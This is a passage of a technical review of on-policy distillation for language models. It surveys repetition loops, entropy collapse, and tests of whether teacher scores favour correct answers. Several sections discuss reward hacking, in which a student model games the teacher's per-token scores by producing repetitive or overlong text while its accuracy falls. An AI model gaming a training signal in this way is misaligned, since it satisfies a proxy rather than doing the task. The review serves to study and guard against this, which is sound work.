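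In one response, the student wrote "You are a helpful assistant." over and over. As the repetitions accumulated, the two models came to assign the highest probability to the same next token every time, and the median KL between them fell to 0.0004.

To test whether repetition itself causes the agreement, the researchers took the repeating unit from each looping response and built prefixes with different numbers of copies. They scored the same later tokens after every prefix, so only the prefix changed. Sixteen repetitions reduced the KL 63-fold and made the teacher's predictions more certain.

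They also cut looping responses 200 tokens after the repetition began and had the teacher write the next 256 tokens. The teacher continued the loop in 93% of cases. It used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and makes loops harder to leave, so the figure would probably be lower if the teacher sampled its tokens as the student does in training.

A teacher in this state can train the student to repeat. Suppose the student gives the token that continues a loop a probability of 0.90 and the teacher gives it 0.99. That token's score is ln(0.99/0.90) = 0.10, so the student becomes more likely to write it again. If the student writes a token that would end the loop, and the teacher's probability for it is a tenth of the student's, the score is −2.3 and the student becomes less likely to end the loop. Once both models are almost certain to continue the loop, the scores are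 close to zero and training no longer moves the student out of it.

Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) had already observed the start of this process in *Demystifying OPD*. In three teacher-student pairs, training went well at first. Then, within about 30 updates, nearly all responses began to hit the length limit, and the share with highly repetitive endings rose from almost zero to between 0.3 and 0.6. Repetitive tokens then made up roughly 30% of the text, and their average score was four to nine times that of other tokens.

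The update doesn't directly reward the student for steering into a loop, although *Mismatch Matters* calls the failure "student-induced teacher hacking". In both papers, the update credits each token with only its own score. The exact gradient of the distance would also credit it with the scores of all later tokens, including any easy agreement it leads to. The student more likely falls into some loops by chance, as it did in 16.8% of responses before training, and then learns to continue them.

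### Training on disagreement

If agreement can be worthless, a student should learn more from the positions where it disagrees with its teacher. *Mismatch Matters* compared training on matched and mismatched positions, measuring average accuracy over eight answers to each problem in nine mathematics benchmarks. Training on the best-matched 60% of positions raised accuracy only from 6.9% to 7.2%, while training on the most mismatched 20% raised it to 14.6%. Ordinary on-policy distillation, which uses every position, left it at 6.9%.

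The comparison doesn't isolate loops, because the two models also agree on a lot of correct, routine text. The extra accuracy didn't come from fewer loops either, since average response length grew from about 22,400 tokens under ordinary on-policy distillation to 29,700. When the teacher and student were similar from the start, the best-matched positions still raised accuracy from 37.1% to 42.2%.

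The paper's proposed method, TIDE, corrects two kinds of disagreement. One is a token that the student writes although the teacher gives it almost no probability. Its score can be hugely negative and dominate the update, so TIDE replaces the score with

h(a) = 2 · (e^(a/2) − 1)

This barely changes the scores for small disagreements (−0.1 becomes −0.098), but no score can go below −2, so −10 becomes −1.99.

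The other kind is a token that the teacher favours and the student almost never writes. Ordinary on-policy distillation can't reward a token that doesn't appear. The researchers looked at positions outside loops where the teacher's first choice was not among the student's top 16. At 95.5% of these, the student would have had less than a 1% chance of producing that token in four attempts. TIDE therefore trains the student directly on the teacher's 16 most likely tokens wherever the student covers them worst, which amounts to forward KL there.

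With the 8B teacher and 1.7B student, TIDE reached 20.3% accuracy, compared with the teacher's 36.6%. Average length fell to about 7,300 tokens, and the share of responses without a final answer fell from 65.5% to 5.4%. With the similar pair, where ordinary on-policy distillation already worked, TIDE raised accuracy only from 45.7% to 46.7%.

### Stopping when the models agree for too long

In *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*, Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) end a response early instead of changing the loss. They argue that the same problem arises after an ordinary reasoning error, because the teacher's predictions adapt to the mistaken text and no longer correct it.

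The KAT method tracks the average reverse KL over the last 64 tokens while the student is writing. It records the lowest average in each recent response and sets a threshold at the 70th percentile of these minimums. After 50 warm-up updates, KAT stops a response once four windows in a row fall below the threshold. It also removes the text from the start of the first of these windows onward, so the student doesn't train on it.

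Averaged over a 1.7B and a 4B student, accuracy rose from 30.3% to 31.1%, and the average response shrank from 1,480 tokens to 596. Training took less than half the GPU hours. When Xin and colleagues put the removed text back into training, accuracy on one benchmark fell, so at least some of that text was harmful.

The results are stronger evidence for shortening responses than for KAT's ability to detect bad text. KAT's threshold is relative, and about 70% of recent responses would have had a window below it even if the student were healthy. By the paper's formulas, consecutive windows start one token apart, so four of them cover only 67 tokens, and a routine stretch of algebra could be that predictable. For the 1.7B student, stopping at random points gave about two thirds of KAT's gain in accuracy. But random stopping made the 4B student worse, while KAT improved it slightly, so the choice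 of stopping point seems to matter.

### Entropy collapse

A student can also easily agree with the teacher by becoming certain of everything it writes. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation* tracked this certainty using the entropy of the student's next-token probabilities. The paper's method keeps the usual update for tokens with positive scores and matches the student to the teacher's most likely tokens at the other positions.

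When the researchers used reverse KL for this matching, the student's entropy rose sharply and then collapsed to almost zero, and its reasoning became much worse. At the same time, the teacher began to give most of the student's tokens a higher probability than the student did. A student with almost no entropy gives its chosen token a probability near 1, so the teacher must have done so too. A repetition loop would produce this combination, and so would any other text that both models can predict with near certainty.

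With forward KL, entropy stayed stable. The gradients show why the direction matters. The forward-KL gradient given earlier, s(v) − t(v), depends only on the gap between the two models' probabilities for token *v*. The reverse-KL gradient is

s(v) · [ ln( s(v)/t(v) ) − KL(s ‖ t) ]

The reverse KL gradient for a token's logit is multiplied by the student's probability for that token, so it almost vanishes for tokens to which the student now gives almost no probability. Suppose only two tokens are possible inside a loop, and the teacher gives the one that ends the loop a probability of 0.05, while the student gives it 0.0001. Forward KL then pushes the student towards ending the loop about 80 times as strongly as reverse KL does.

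A student that has learned the right answers also becomes more certain, so low entropy alone doesn't prove failure. In this study, ordinary on-policy distillation also removed much of the student's entropy, yet it improved accuracy from two of the three starting points tested.

### Why this is not overfitting, and how to measure it

In *Mismatch Matters*, the student trains on each response for only one update, so there is no fixed set of responses to memorise. Luo and colleagues also saw the loops on held-out problems, where repetition and truncation jumped at nearly the same update as in training.

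The student isn't copying its teacher too faithfully either, because a perfect copy would solve as many problems as the 8B teacher does when it starts from the prompt, which is far more than the student solves. The teacher is weak at continuing text that it would rarely have written itself. By the three measurements used so far, a looping student can look like a case of proxy over-optimisation, because its distance from the teacher, measured on the student's own text, falls while its answers get worse. The distance measured on the teacher's text may be rising at the same time.

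Replacing the teacher with an oracle wouldn't necessarily solve this. If the oracle is itself a language model, it may also assign high probability to the next repetition. The reverse KL from the oracle, measured on the student's text, could then fall along with the reverse KL from the teacher.

A developer can separate better predictions from easier text by keeping some text fixed. Let D(w, m) be the average distance per token between model *m* and the teacher on text written by model *w*. The change in the measured distance between an old and a new checkpoint is then

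D(new, new) − D(old, old) = [D(old, new) − D(old, old)] + [D(new, new) − D(old, new)]

The first bracket shows how much the student's predictions improved on the same text, and the second shows the effect of the change in text. If nearly all of the fall comes from the second bracket, the student has learned little from its teacher. Song and Zheng describe a measure from privacy research, Teacher Alignment Gain, that uses the first bracket (with the sign reversed) to help identify which prompts a student trained on.

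Measuring on teacher-written responses is also worthwhile, because the student can't influence that text, but it can miss loops too. Suppose a student matches its teacher on all normal text, except that at each token it has a 0.1% chance of entering a loop it never leaves. This adds only about 0.001 per token to the forward KL on teacher-written text, yet 63% of the student's own responses will be in a loop by their thousandth token.

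Repetition and length therefore need direct checks. Luo and colleagues count a response as repetitive if a standard compression program can shrink its last 10,000 characters more than tenfold. This works for long mathematical solutions, but shorter outputs would need another measure, such as the share of repeated phrases. The share of responses that hit the length limit is even easier to record.

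Accuracy should be measured too, but it can't replace these checks. When *Mismatch Matters* reduced the weight on TIDE's forward-KL part to a quarter, accuracy barely changed, from 20.3% to 20.1%, but average length rose from 7,300 tokens to 26,900, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from about 5% to about 42%.

### Why the T5 students may have escaped

These results appear to conflict with those of Tiapkin and colleagues, whose student models improved throughout 50 epochs of training on responses they had freshly generated, but the set-ups differ in almost every respect.

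| | Tiapkin and colleagues | *Mismatch Matters*, main pair | Luo and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student | T5, 250M | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B |
| Teacher | T5, 800M | Qwen3-8B | Reasoning models, 7B |
| Output | Mostly short summaries, translations and answers | Mathematical solutions of up to 7,168 tokens | Long mathematical solutions |
| Starting point | Fine-tuned on the oracle's answers | Base model | Fine-tuned on 33,000 worked solutions |
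| Loss | Forward KL over the whole vocabulary in the main runs | Reverse KL, estimated from the token written | Reverse KL, estimated from the token written |

The T5 students avoided repetition loops even though they trained for far more updates than the Qwen student. Their fifty epochs on XSum took more than 300,000 updates, while the Qwen student's single epoch took about 270.

Output length could explain much of the difference. With the same 0.1% chance per token, only 3% of 30-token summaries would enter a loop, and any loop would soon stop because the summary would end. Xin and colleagues also found that KAT stopped helping when they limited responses to 256 tokens, which they attribute to how little low-KL text was left to remove. Nobody appears to have repeated the T5 experiment with long outputs.

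The loss is another strong candidate. In *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation*, an 8B student was trained on its own text with forward KL at every position. Its entropy stayed near the starting level and its accuracy rose from 36.5% to 40.9%. Ordinary on-policy distillation from the same starting point reduced accuracy to 34.8%. Training on student-written text is therefore not enough to cause the collapse. The corresponding T5 test would train on student-written summaries with the sampled reverse-KL update and count repetitions.

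Supervised training before distillation may help, but it doesn't reliably prevent loops. The 8B student lost accuracy in distillation after 1,000 steps of supervised training, but gained accuracy when it started from 3,000 steps. The students of Luo and colleagues collapsed despite their fine-tuning. The similarity between teacher and student may matter more. The T5 teacher and student came from the same family and had learned from the same oracle, which makes them more like the similar pair in *Mismatch Matters*, for which ordinary on-policy distillation worked well.

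On-policy distillation can give very different results even with the same models. Xin and colleagues used the same 8B teacher, 1.7B student and training problems as *Mismatch Matters*. Ordinary on-policy distillation raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 20.6% to 41.6% in their experiment, but only from 23.8% to 26.5% in *Mismatch Matters*. Xin and colleagues computed the reverse KL at each position from the 64 most likely tokens plus the remaining probability, rather than from only the token the student wrote, and their student's responses averaged about 1,000 tokens. The studies also sampled and evaluated responses differently, so the comparison can't show which change helped, but it does show that the failure depends on more than the direction of the KL.

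T5 and the Qwen models differ in architecture. T5 processes the prompt in a separate encoder, whose output is available at every token it generates, while the Qwen models process the prompt and response as one sequence. T5's design might help the prompt keep influencing the output during a long repetition, but nobody has compared the two architectures under the same loss and length limit.

The T5 measurements could also have missed some loops, because the true distance in the main runs is a forward KL on oracle-written responses, and a small chance of entering a loop barely affects it. Counting repeated phrases in the T5 students' own summaries would show whether loops occurred, without any new training.

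The most useful missing control for the Qwen models is a student trained with the same loss on new teacher-written responses. If that student never learned to loop, a student's influence over its own training text would be a necessary part of the failure. Luo and colleagues came close by adding a fixed worked solution from another model to each group of student-written responses, along with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty alone raised the 1.5B student's accuracy from 28.0% to 29.7%, and adding the solutions raised it to 35.7%. The T5 experiment reversed this mix, and some fresh student-written text protected a student that trained mostly on fixed responses.

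## Testing whether the teacher prefers correct answers

A teacher can reward bad text that contains no repetition, for example by scoring a fluent wrong solution above a correct one. In mathematics a developer can test for this because a program can check final answers. The student writes several answers to each problem, the teacher scores them, and the developer compares the scores of the right and wrong answers. The developer can do this before any training and without an oracle.

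### Ranking the student's first answers

In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) call the score teacher advantage. For each token, it is the log-ratio ln(t(y)/s(y)) from on-policy distillation, which they average over the response. They ranked the initial student's responses by this average and divided them into ten equal groups, from A1 (lowest) to A10 (highest).

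They compared two teacher-student pairs. In the successful pair, the student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which other researchers had trained from the same model with reinforcement learning. Correct answers became more common towards A10, and responses became shorter. In the collapsing pair, the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the teacher was Qwen3-4B. Accuracy was close to zero even in the highest group, while length and repetition rose towards A10. One A10 response, to a problem about walking speeds, consists almost entirely of "T 10" repeated more than 2,000 times.

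In both pairs, training then made the highly ranked kind of response more common. These are the results on 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| Model | Correct | Average tokens | Hit length limit | Severe repetition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student, after | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
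| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student, after | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

A ranking of the first answers can predict this because distillation seems mostly to change how often the student gives answers it could already give. After extra sampling and manual checks, Cui and colleagues found no problem that JustRL's trained student could solve and the initial student could not. They gave the extra samples only to the initial student, which makes that result more likely. Training raised the success rate on 90.6% of the problems the initial student could already solve.

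The JustRL pair is close to a best case for the test. In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty turns a starting model *s* into

t(y) ∝ s(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

where r(y) is the reward for response *y* and β is the strength of the penalty. If the student is the model that the teacher started from, ln(t(y)/s(y)) equals r(y)/β plus a constant for each prompt. The log-ratio for a whole response then ranks answers by the reward in the teacher's own training. JustRL's training need not have followed this formula exactly, but its log-ratio should still mostly reflect what reinforcement learning changed. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base differ in size and in most of their later training, so their log-ratio reflects many things besides correctness.

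A high rank also doesn't mean that the teacher gives a response a higher probability than the student does. The expected score at any prefix is minus the reverse KL, so most responses have a negative average score, and a loop that scores about zero can rank near the top.

### Reward hacking or overfitting

Cui and colleagues call the collapse reward hacking, but they also write that the student "overfit" to the responses with high teacher advantage. They base this on a measure called the selection gap. They took a fixed set of the initial student's responses and calculated how much training changed the student's log-loss on each. The gap is the average change for the 10% with the lowest teacher advantage, minus the average change for the 10% with the highest. The gap reached 0.07 for JustRL's student and about 26 for Qwen3-4B's.

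A gap of 26 shows that the student learned to tell the two groups apart, but it doesn't show memorisation. If the log-loss is an average per token, as the tiny value for JustRL's student suggests, most of the gap must come from the student learning to avoid the responses the teacher disliked. Guessing uniformly among Qwen3's roughly 150,000 tokens gives a loss of only 12, so the loss on the liked responses can't have fallen by more than about that much.

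As in *Mismatch Matters*, the student trained on each response only once, which also counts against memorisation. The collapse appeared on AIME problems too, although the training prompts came from a different collection. In a further run, Cui and colleagues excluded from the loss any response that had reached the length limit or otherwise failed. Only about 10% of the responses still contributed to training, which should have made any overfitting worse, but the student recovered from the collapse. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks was 13.2%, compared with 10.2% without the exclusion. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the same change gained only half a point.

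Reward hacking is therefore the better term, even though the student's accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4% as it became worse at ending its responses. Only 0.6% of responses finished within the limit, so nearly all the correct ones must have been cut off. The grading program accepts the last boxed whole number anywhere in a response, so it marks a response correct even if the text continues after the answer.

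Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, offer a simpler explanation for that. They distilled the same teacher into the same student and found that the two models use different stop tokens. When the student stops, the teacher gives the student's stop token a low probability, even if the teacher would have stopped there too, so training teaches the student not to stop. The student's probability for its own stop token fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero. It almost never sampled the teacher's stop token, because it gave that token a probability of about 10⁻¹¹.

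The ranking would also be distorted if the student and teacher used different stop tokens. Suppose the student gives its stop token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it one in a million. The token's score is then −13.6, which lowers the average of a 300-token response by 0.045. A response that runs into the length limit has no stop token and avoids this penalty.

When Yang and colleagues treated the two stop tokens as one action, response lengths stayed much closer to the teacher's. Letting generation end at either token without changing the scores made almost no difference. The stop-token mismatch probably doesn't fully explain the collapse that Cui and colleagues observed, because the completed responses in their further run still ended with a stop token, and that run recovered. Yang and colleagues also found, in another model family, a late increase in length that remained after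 the correction. Rerunning the collapsing pair with merged stop tokens and ranking its first responses again would show how much of the teacher's apparent preference for long answers remains.

### Four teachers and a measure of informativeness

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, reduce the comparison of right and wrong answers to one number. Write ā for a response's average log-ratio per token. Informativeness is then

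I = (average of ā over correct responses) − (average of ā over incorrect responses)

A positive value means that the teacher's scores favour the student's correct answers, and a negative value means that they favour its wrong ones.

Suppose a student writes two correct answers with average token scores of −0.20 and −0.30, and four wrong ones with averages of −0.35, −0.45, −0.40 and −0.40. The group averages are −0.25 and −0.40, so *I* is 0.15. Now suppose the last two wrong answers, each 1,000 tokens long, are each followed by a loop of 7,000 tokens that score zero. Their averages rise to −0.05, the average for wrong answers rises to −0.225, and *I* falls to −0.025. The teacher now appears to prefer wrong answers, although its scores for the reasoning before the loops haven't changed.

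Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student. The four teachers were Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, and a version of each trained further with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning used here to reward correct answers. The 4B GRPO teacher was the best at mathematics, averaging 65.4% on seven benchmarks, compared with 50.2% for the 1.7B GRPO teacher.

| Teacher | Informativeness during training | Student's progress |
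| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | Near zero | Fast at first, then a plateau |
| Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO | Negative, then positive | Late rise to the best result |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | Stays negative | Early fall and a low ceiling |

Their explanation is that the best model was the least effective teacher because its solutions were too unlike the student's. The teacher's scores on the student's text therefore reflected this difference more than correctness, and pushed the student away from some of its own correct answers.

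The size of the failure is uncertain because the paper's results are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues write that the student of the 4B GRPO teacher stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. In their results table, it scores 9.4% with ordinary on-policy distillation and 13.5% with a version that clips extreme scores, which they used to compare the four teachers. With clipping, its average over all seven benchmarks is 28.1%, only half a point below the student of the 1.7B GRPO teacher. Qwen3-1.7B itself averages 26.1%, so by these figures the 4B GRPO model could be the worst of the four teachers only if Qwen3-1.7B's student outperformed its own teacher by more than two points. The table does support the narrower claim that a teacher 15 points better than another did not produce a better student.

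How informative the teacher is also depends on the student. When Wang and colleagues used the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B as the student instead of the base model, the 4B GRPO teacher produced the better student, by an average of one point on four competition benchmarks. This fits their explanation, since the post-trained student's text should be more familiar to the teacher, but a one-point difference is weak evidence.

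Even accurate measurements of informativeness wouldn't be enough to choose a teacher. The two ordinary Qwen3 models had informativeness near zero, meaning their scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones, yet they produced quick early gains in the student. Some of that gain may have come from learning to present an answer properly, since the base student scored 18% on MATH500, an easier benchmark, compared with 73% for Qwen3-1.7B.

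### How often wrong answers score higher

Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The student wrote 16 answers to each question, and the researchers added up ln(s(y)/t(y)) over the tokens of each one. A lower total means that the teacher favours the answer more, relative to the student. The table shows how often a wrong answer had a lower total than a correct one:

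| Student | Teacher | Mathematics (BigMath, level 5) | Everyday knowledge (CSQA) | Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Graduate-level knowledge (superGPQA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | 27.0% | 39.2% | 27.8% | 37.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-27B | 26.4% | 38.5% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 39.0% | 36.7% | 47.6% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-14B | 38.6% | 33.6% | 47.1% | 61.5% |
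| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | 37.9% | 31.9% | 50.4% | 65.6% |

Scores unrelated to correctness would give a rate of 50%, so most of these teachers favour correct answers, but far from reliably. Larger teachers help little. Going from 12 to 27 billion parameters in the Gemma family lowers the rate by about one point at most. In the Qwen family, going from 8 to 32 billion lowers it by five points on everyday knowledge and raises it by six on superGPQA.

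A teacher's own mistakes don't fully explain these rates. Gemma-3-12B answers 24.0% of superGPQA questions correctly and Qwen3-8B answers 32.1%, yet the Gemma teacher favours wrong answers much less often. Lucky guesses by the student don't explain the highest rates either. Qwen3-1.7B gets 13.5% of superGPQA right, not much better than chance on questions with about ten options, so the reasoning behind many of its correct answers is probably no better than the reasoning behind its wrong ones. That would move the rate towards 50%, but not up to 65.6%.

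Zhan and colleagues describe the result as teachers assigning higher likelihood to wrong answers, but the totals also include the student's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives a right and a wrong answer the same log-probability, −100, while the student gives them −60 and −80. Subtracting the teacher's log-probability from the student's gives totals of 40 for the right answer and 20 for the wrong one. The lower total counts as preferred, so the wrong answer wins only because the student gives it a lower probability. The log-ratio is the right quantity for predicting what distillation will reinforce, but a developer should also report the teacher's log-probability separately to show which answers the teacher rates as more likely.

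A further experiment shows that the preference rate does not always identify a harmful teacher. Zhan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to retrain Qwen3-8B in two ways, keeping it accurate while moving its outputs either closer to a small model's or further away. On MMLU-Pro, the closer version's preference rate for wrong answers was 36.6%, compared with 47.6% for the original teacher, and its student's accuracy was 54.6% instead of 45.7%. The more distant version had about the same preference rate as the original, at 47.2%, but its student's accuracy collapsed to 12.3%.

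### What else can drive the scores

As with the repetition loops, padding an answer with easy tokens can improve its average score per token while making its total worse. On mathematics, the reverse KL between Qwen3-1.7B and its teachers is about 0.2 per token, so 500 extra ordinary tokens make the total about 100 worse. Wang and colleagues saw average advantage rise while accuracy fell, both when students wrote increasingly long responses and when they stopped after a safe opening sentence. A developer can control for length by comparing right and wrong answers of similar length, excluding those that hit the length limit, and merging equivalent stop tokens. If the answers rank differently by total than by average, length is probably the cause.

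Problem difficulty affects any test that pools answers to different problems, as informativeness does. Suppose a student writes ten answers to an easy problem, eight of them correct, and ten to a hard problem, one of them correct. The teacher's average log-ratio is −0.1 for every answer to the easy problem and −0.3 for every answer to the hard one. Informativeness is then 0.14, although the teacher doesn't distinguish correct from incorrect answers on either problem. Comparing only answers to the same problem, as Zhan and colleagues did, removes this effect.

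Comparing correct and wrong answers within each problem leaves fewer usable answers, since a problem the student always gets wrong contributes nothing. Samples can be small even without this restriction. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested two teachers on the same 120 AIME answers, of which 17 were correct. With either teacher, a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 70% of the time (0.704 and 0.690). With only 17 correct answers, the standard error of each figure is about 0.07, so the test can't rank the two teachers, and the researchers draw no strong conclusion from the difference.

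Style is harder to remove. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports that differences in wording or formatting can produce large log-ratios even when the student expresses the same mathematical idea. One control is to rewrite each solution in another style without changing its steps, then measure how much its score changes. If rewriting changes scores as much as correctness does, the ranking is weak evidence of whether the teacher prefers correct mathematics.

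*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes a more precise test. It arranges many student answers to one problem as a tree that branches wherever the answers diverge. At each branch, the teacher is useful if it gives more probability than the student does to the tokens that lead to correct answers. The text before the branch is identical, so its style and length can't affect the comparison. The test requires many answers, because each branch needs enough of them to show which tokens lead to correct answers.

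A teacher's scores can be completely uninformative on text that is unfamiliar to it. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, distilled two teachers into Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Training was stable when the teacher was a larger model from the same family. When the teacher was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model from a later family, the student's performance deteriorated and its responses grew without limit after about 100 steps. The researchers attribute this to student tokens that the teacher gives almost zero probability, which produce huge penalties but don't show the student what to write instead.

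A few such tokens can also determine where a response ranks. A developer can count them in right and wrong answers, and repeat the ranking with clipped scores or with the difference t(y) − s(y). *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* uses this difference, which can't go below −1. It is also useful to compare the results with those from a teacher in the student's own family, preferably one of similar accuracy.

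The test also requires answers that a program can check. A program can run code against test cases, but it can't check summaries or advice this way. For those, a developer could ask experts to grade a small sample without seeing the teacher's scores. A reward model could grade many more answers, but like the teacher, it is an imperfect measure of quality, and it may share the teacher's preferences. Even in mathematics, invalid reasoning can lead to a correct final answer. Cui and colleagues found three such cases when they manually checked problems that only a trained student had appeared to solve.

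Finally, a ranking taken before training can go out of date. The 1.7B GRPO teacher's informativeness was negative at first, so a developer who relied on an early test would have rejected the teacher that produced the best student. A developer could also accept a teacher that scores the first responses sensibly but may not do so for later ones, because students' responses change during training. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), they grew longer and used more words such as "wait" and "hmm", eventually exceeding the teacher's.

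The remedy is to repeat the test on new responses throughout training. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) build such a check into distillation in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*. They keep a correct response only if its average log-ratio is zero or higher, and a wrong response only if its average log-ratio is zero or lower. A substantial share of responses failed this check throughout training. Discarding them raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 40.7% to 45.9% for a 4-billion-parameter student and from 44.3% to 49.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

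The check needs no extra responses, but zero is a strict threshold for correct answers. Log-ratios on the student's own text tend to be negative, so the filter can discard a correct answer because the student's wording differs from the teacher's. The filter also uses correctness labels in training, which ordinary distillation doesn't, so some of the gain may come from those labels rather than from removing misleading scores. Discarding the same number of right and wrong answers at random would help separate the two effects.
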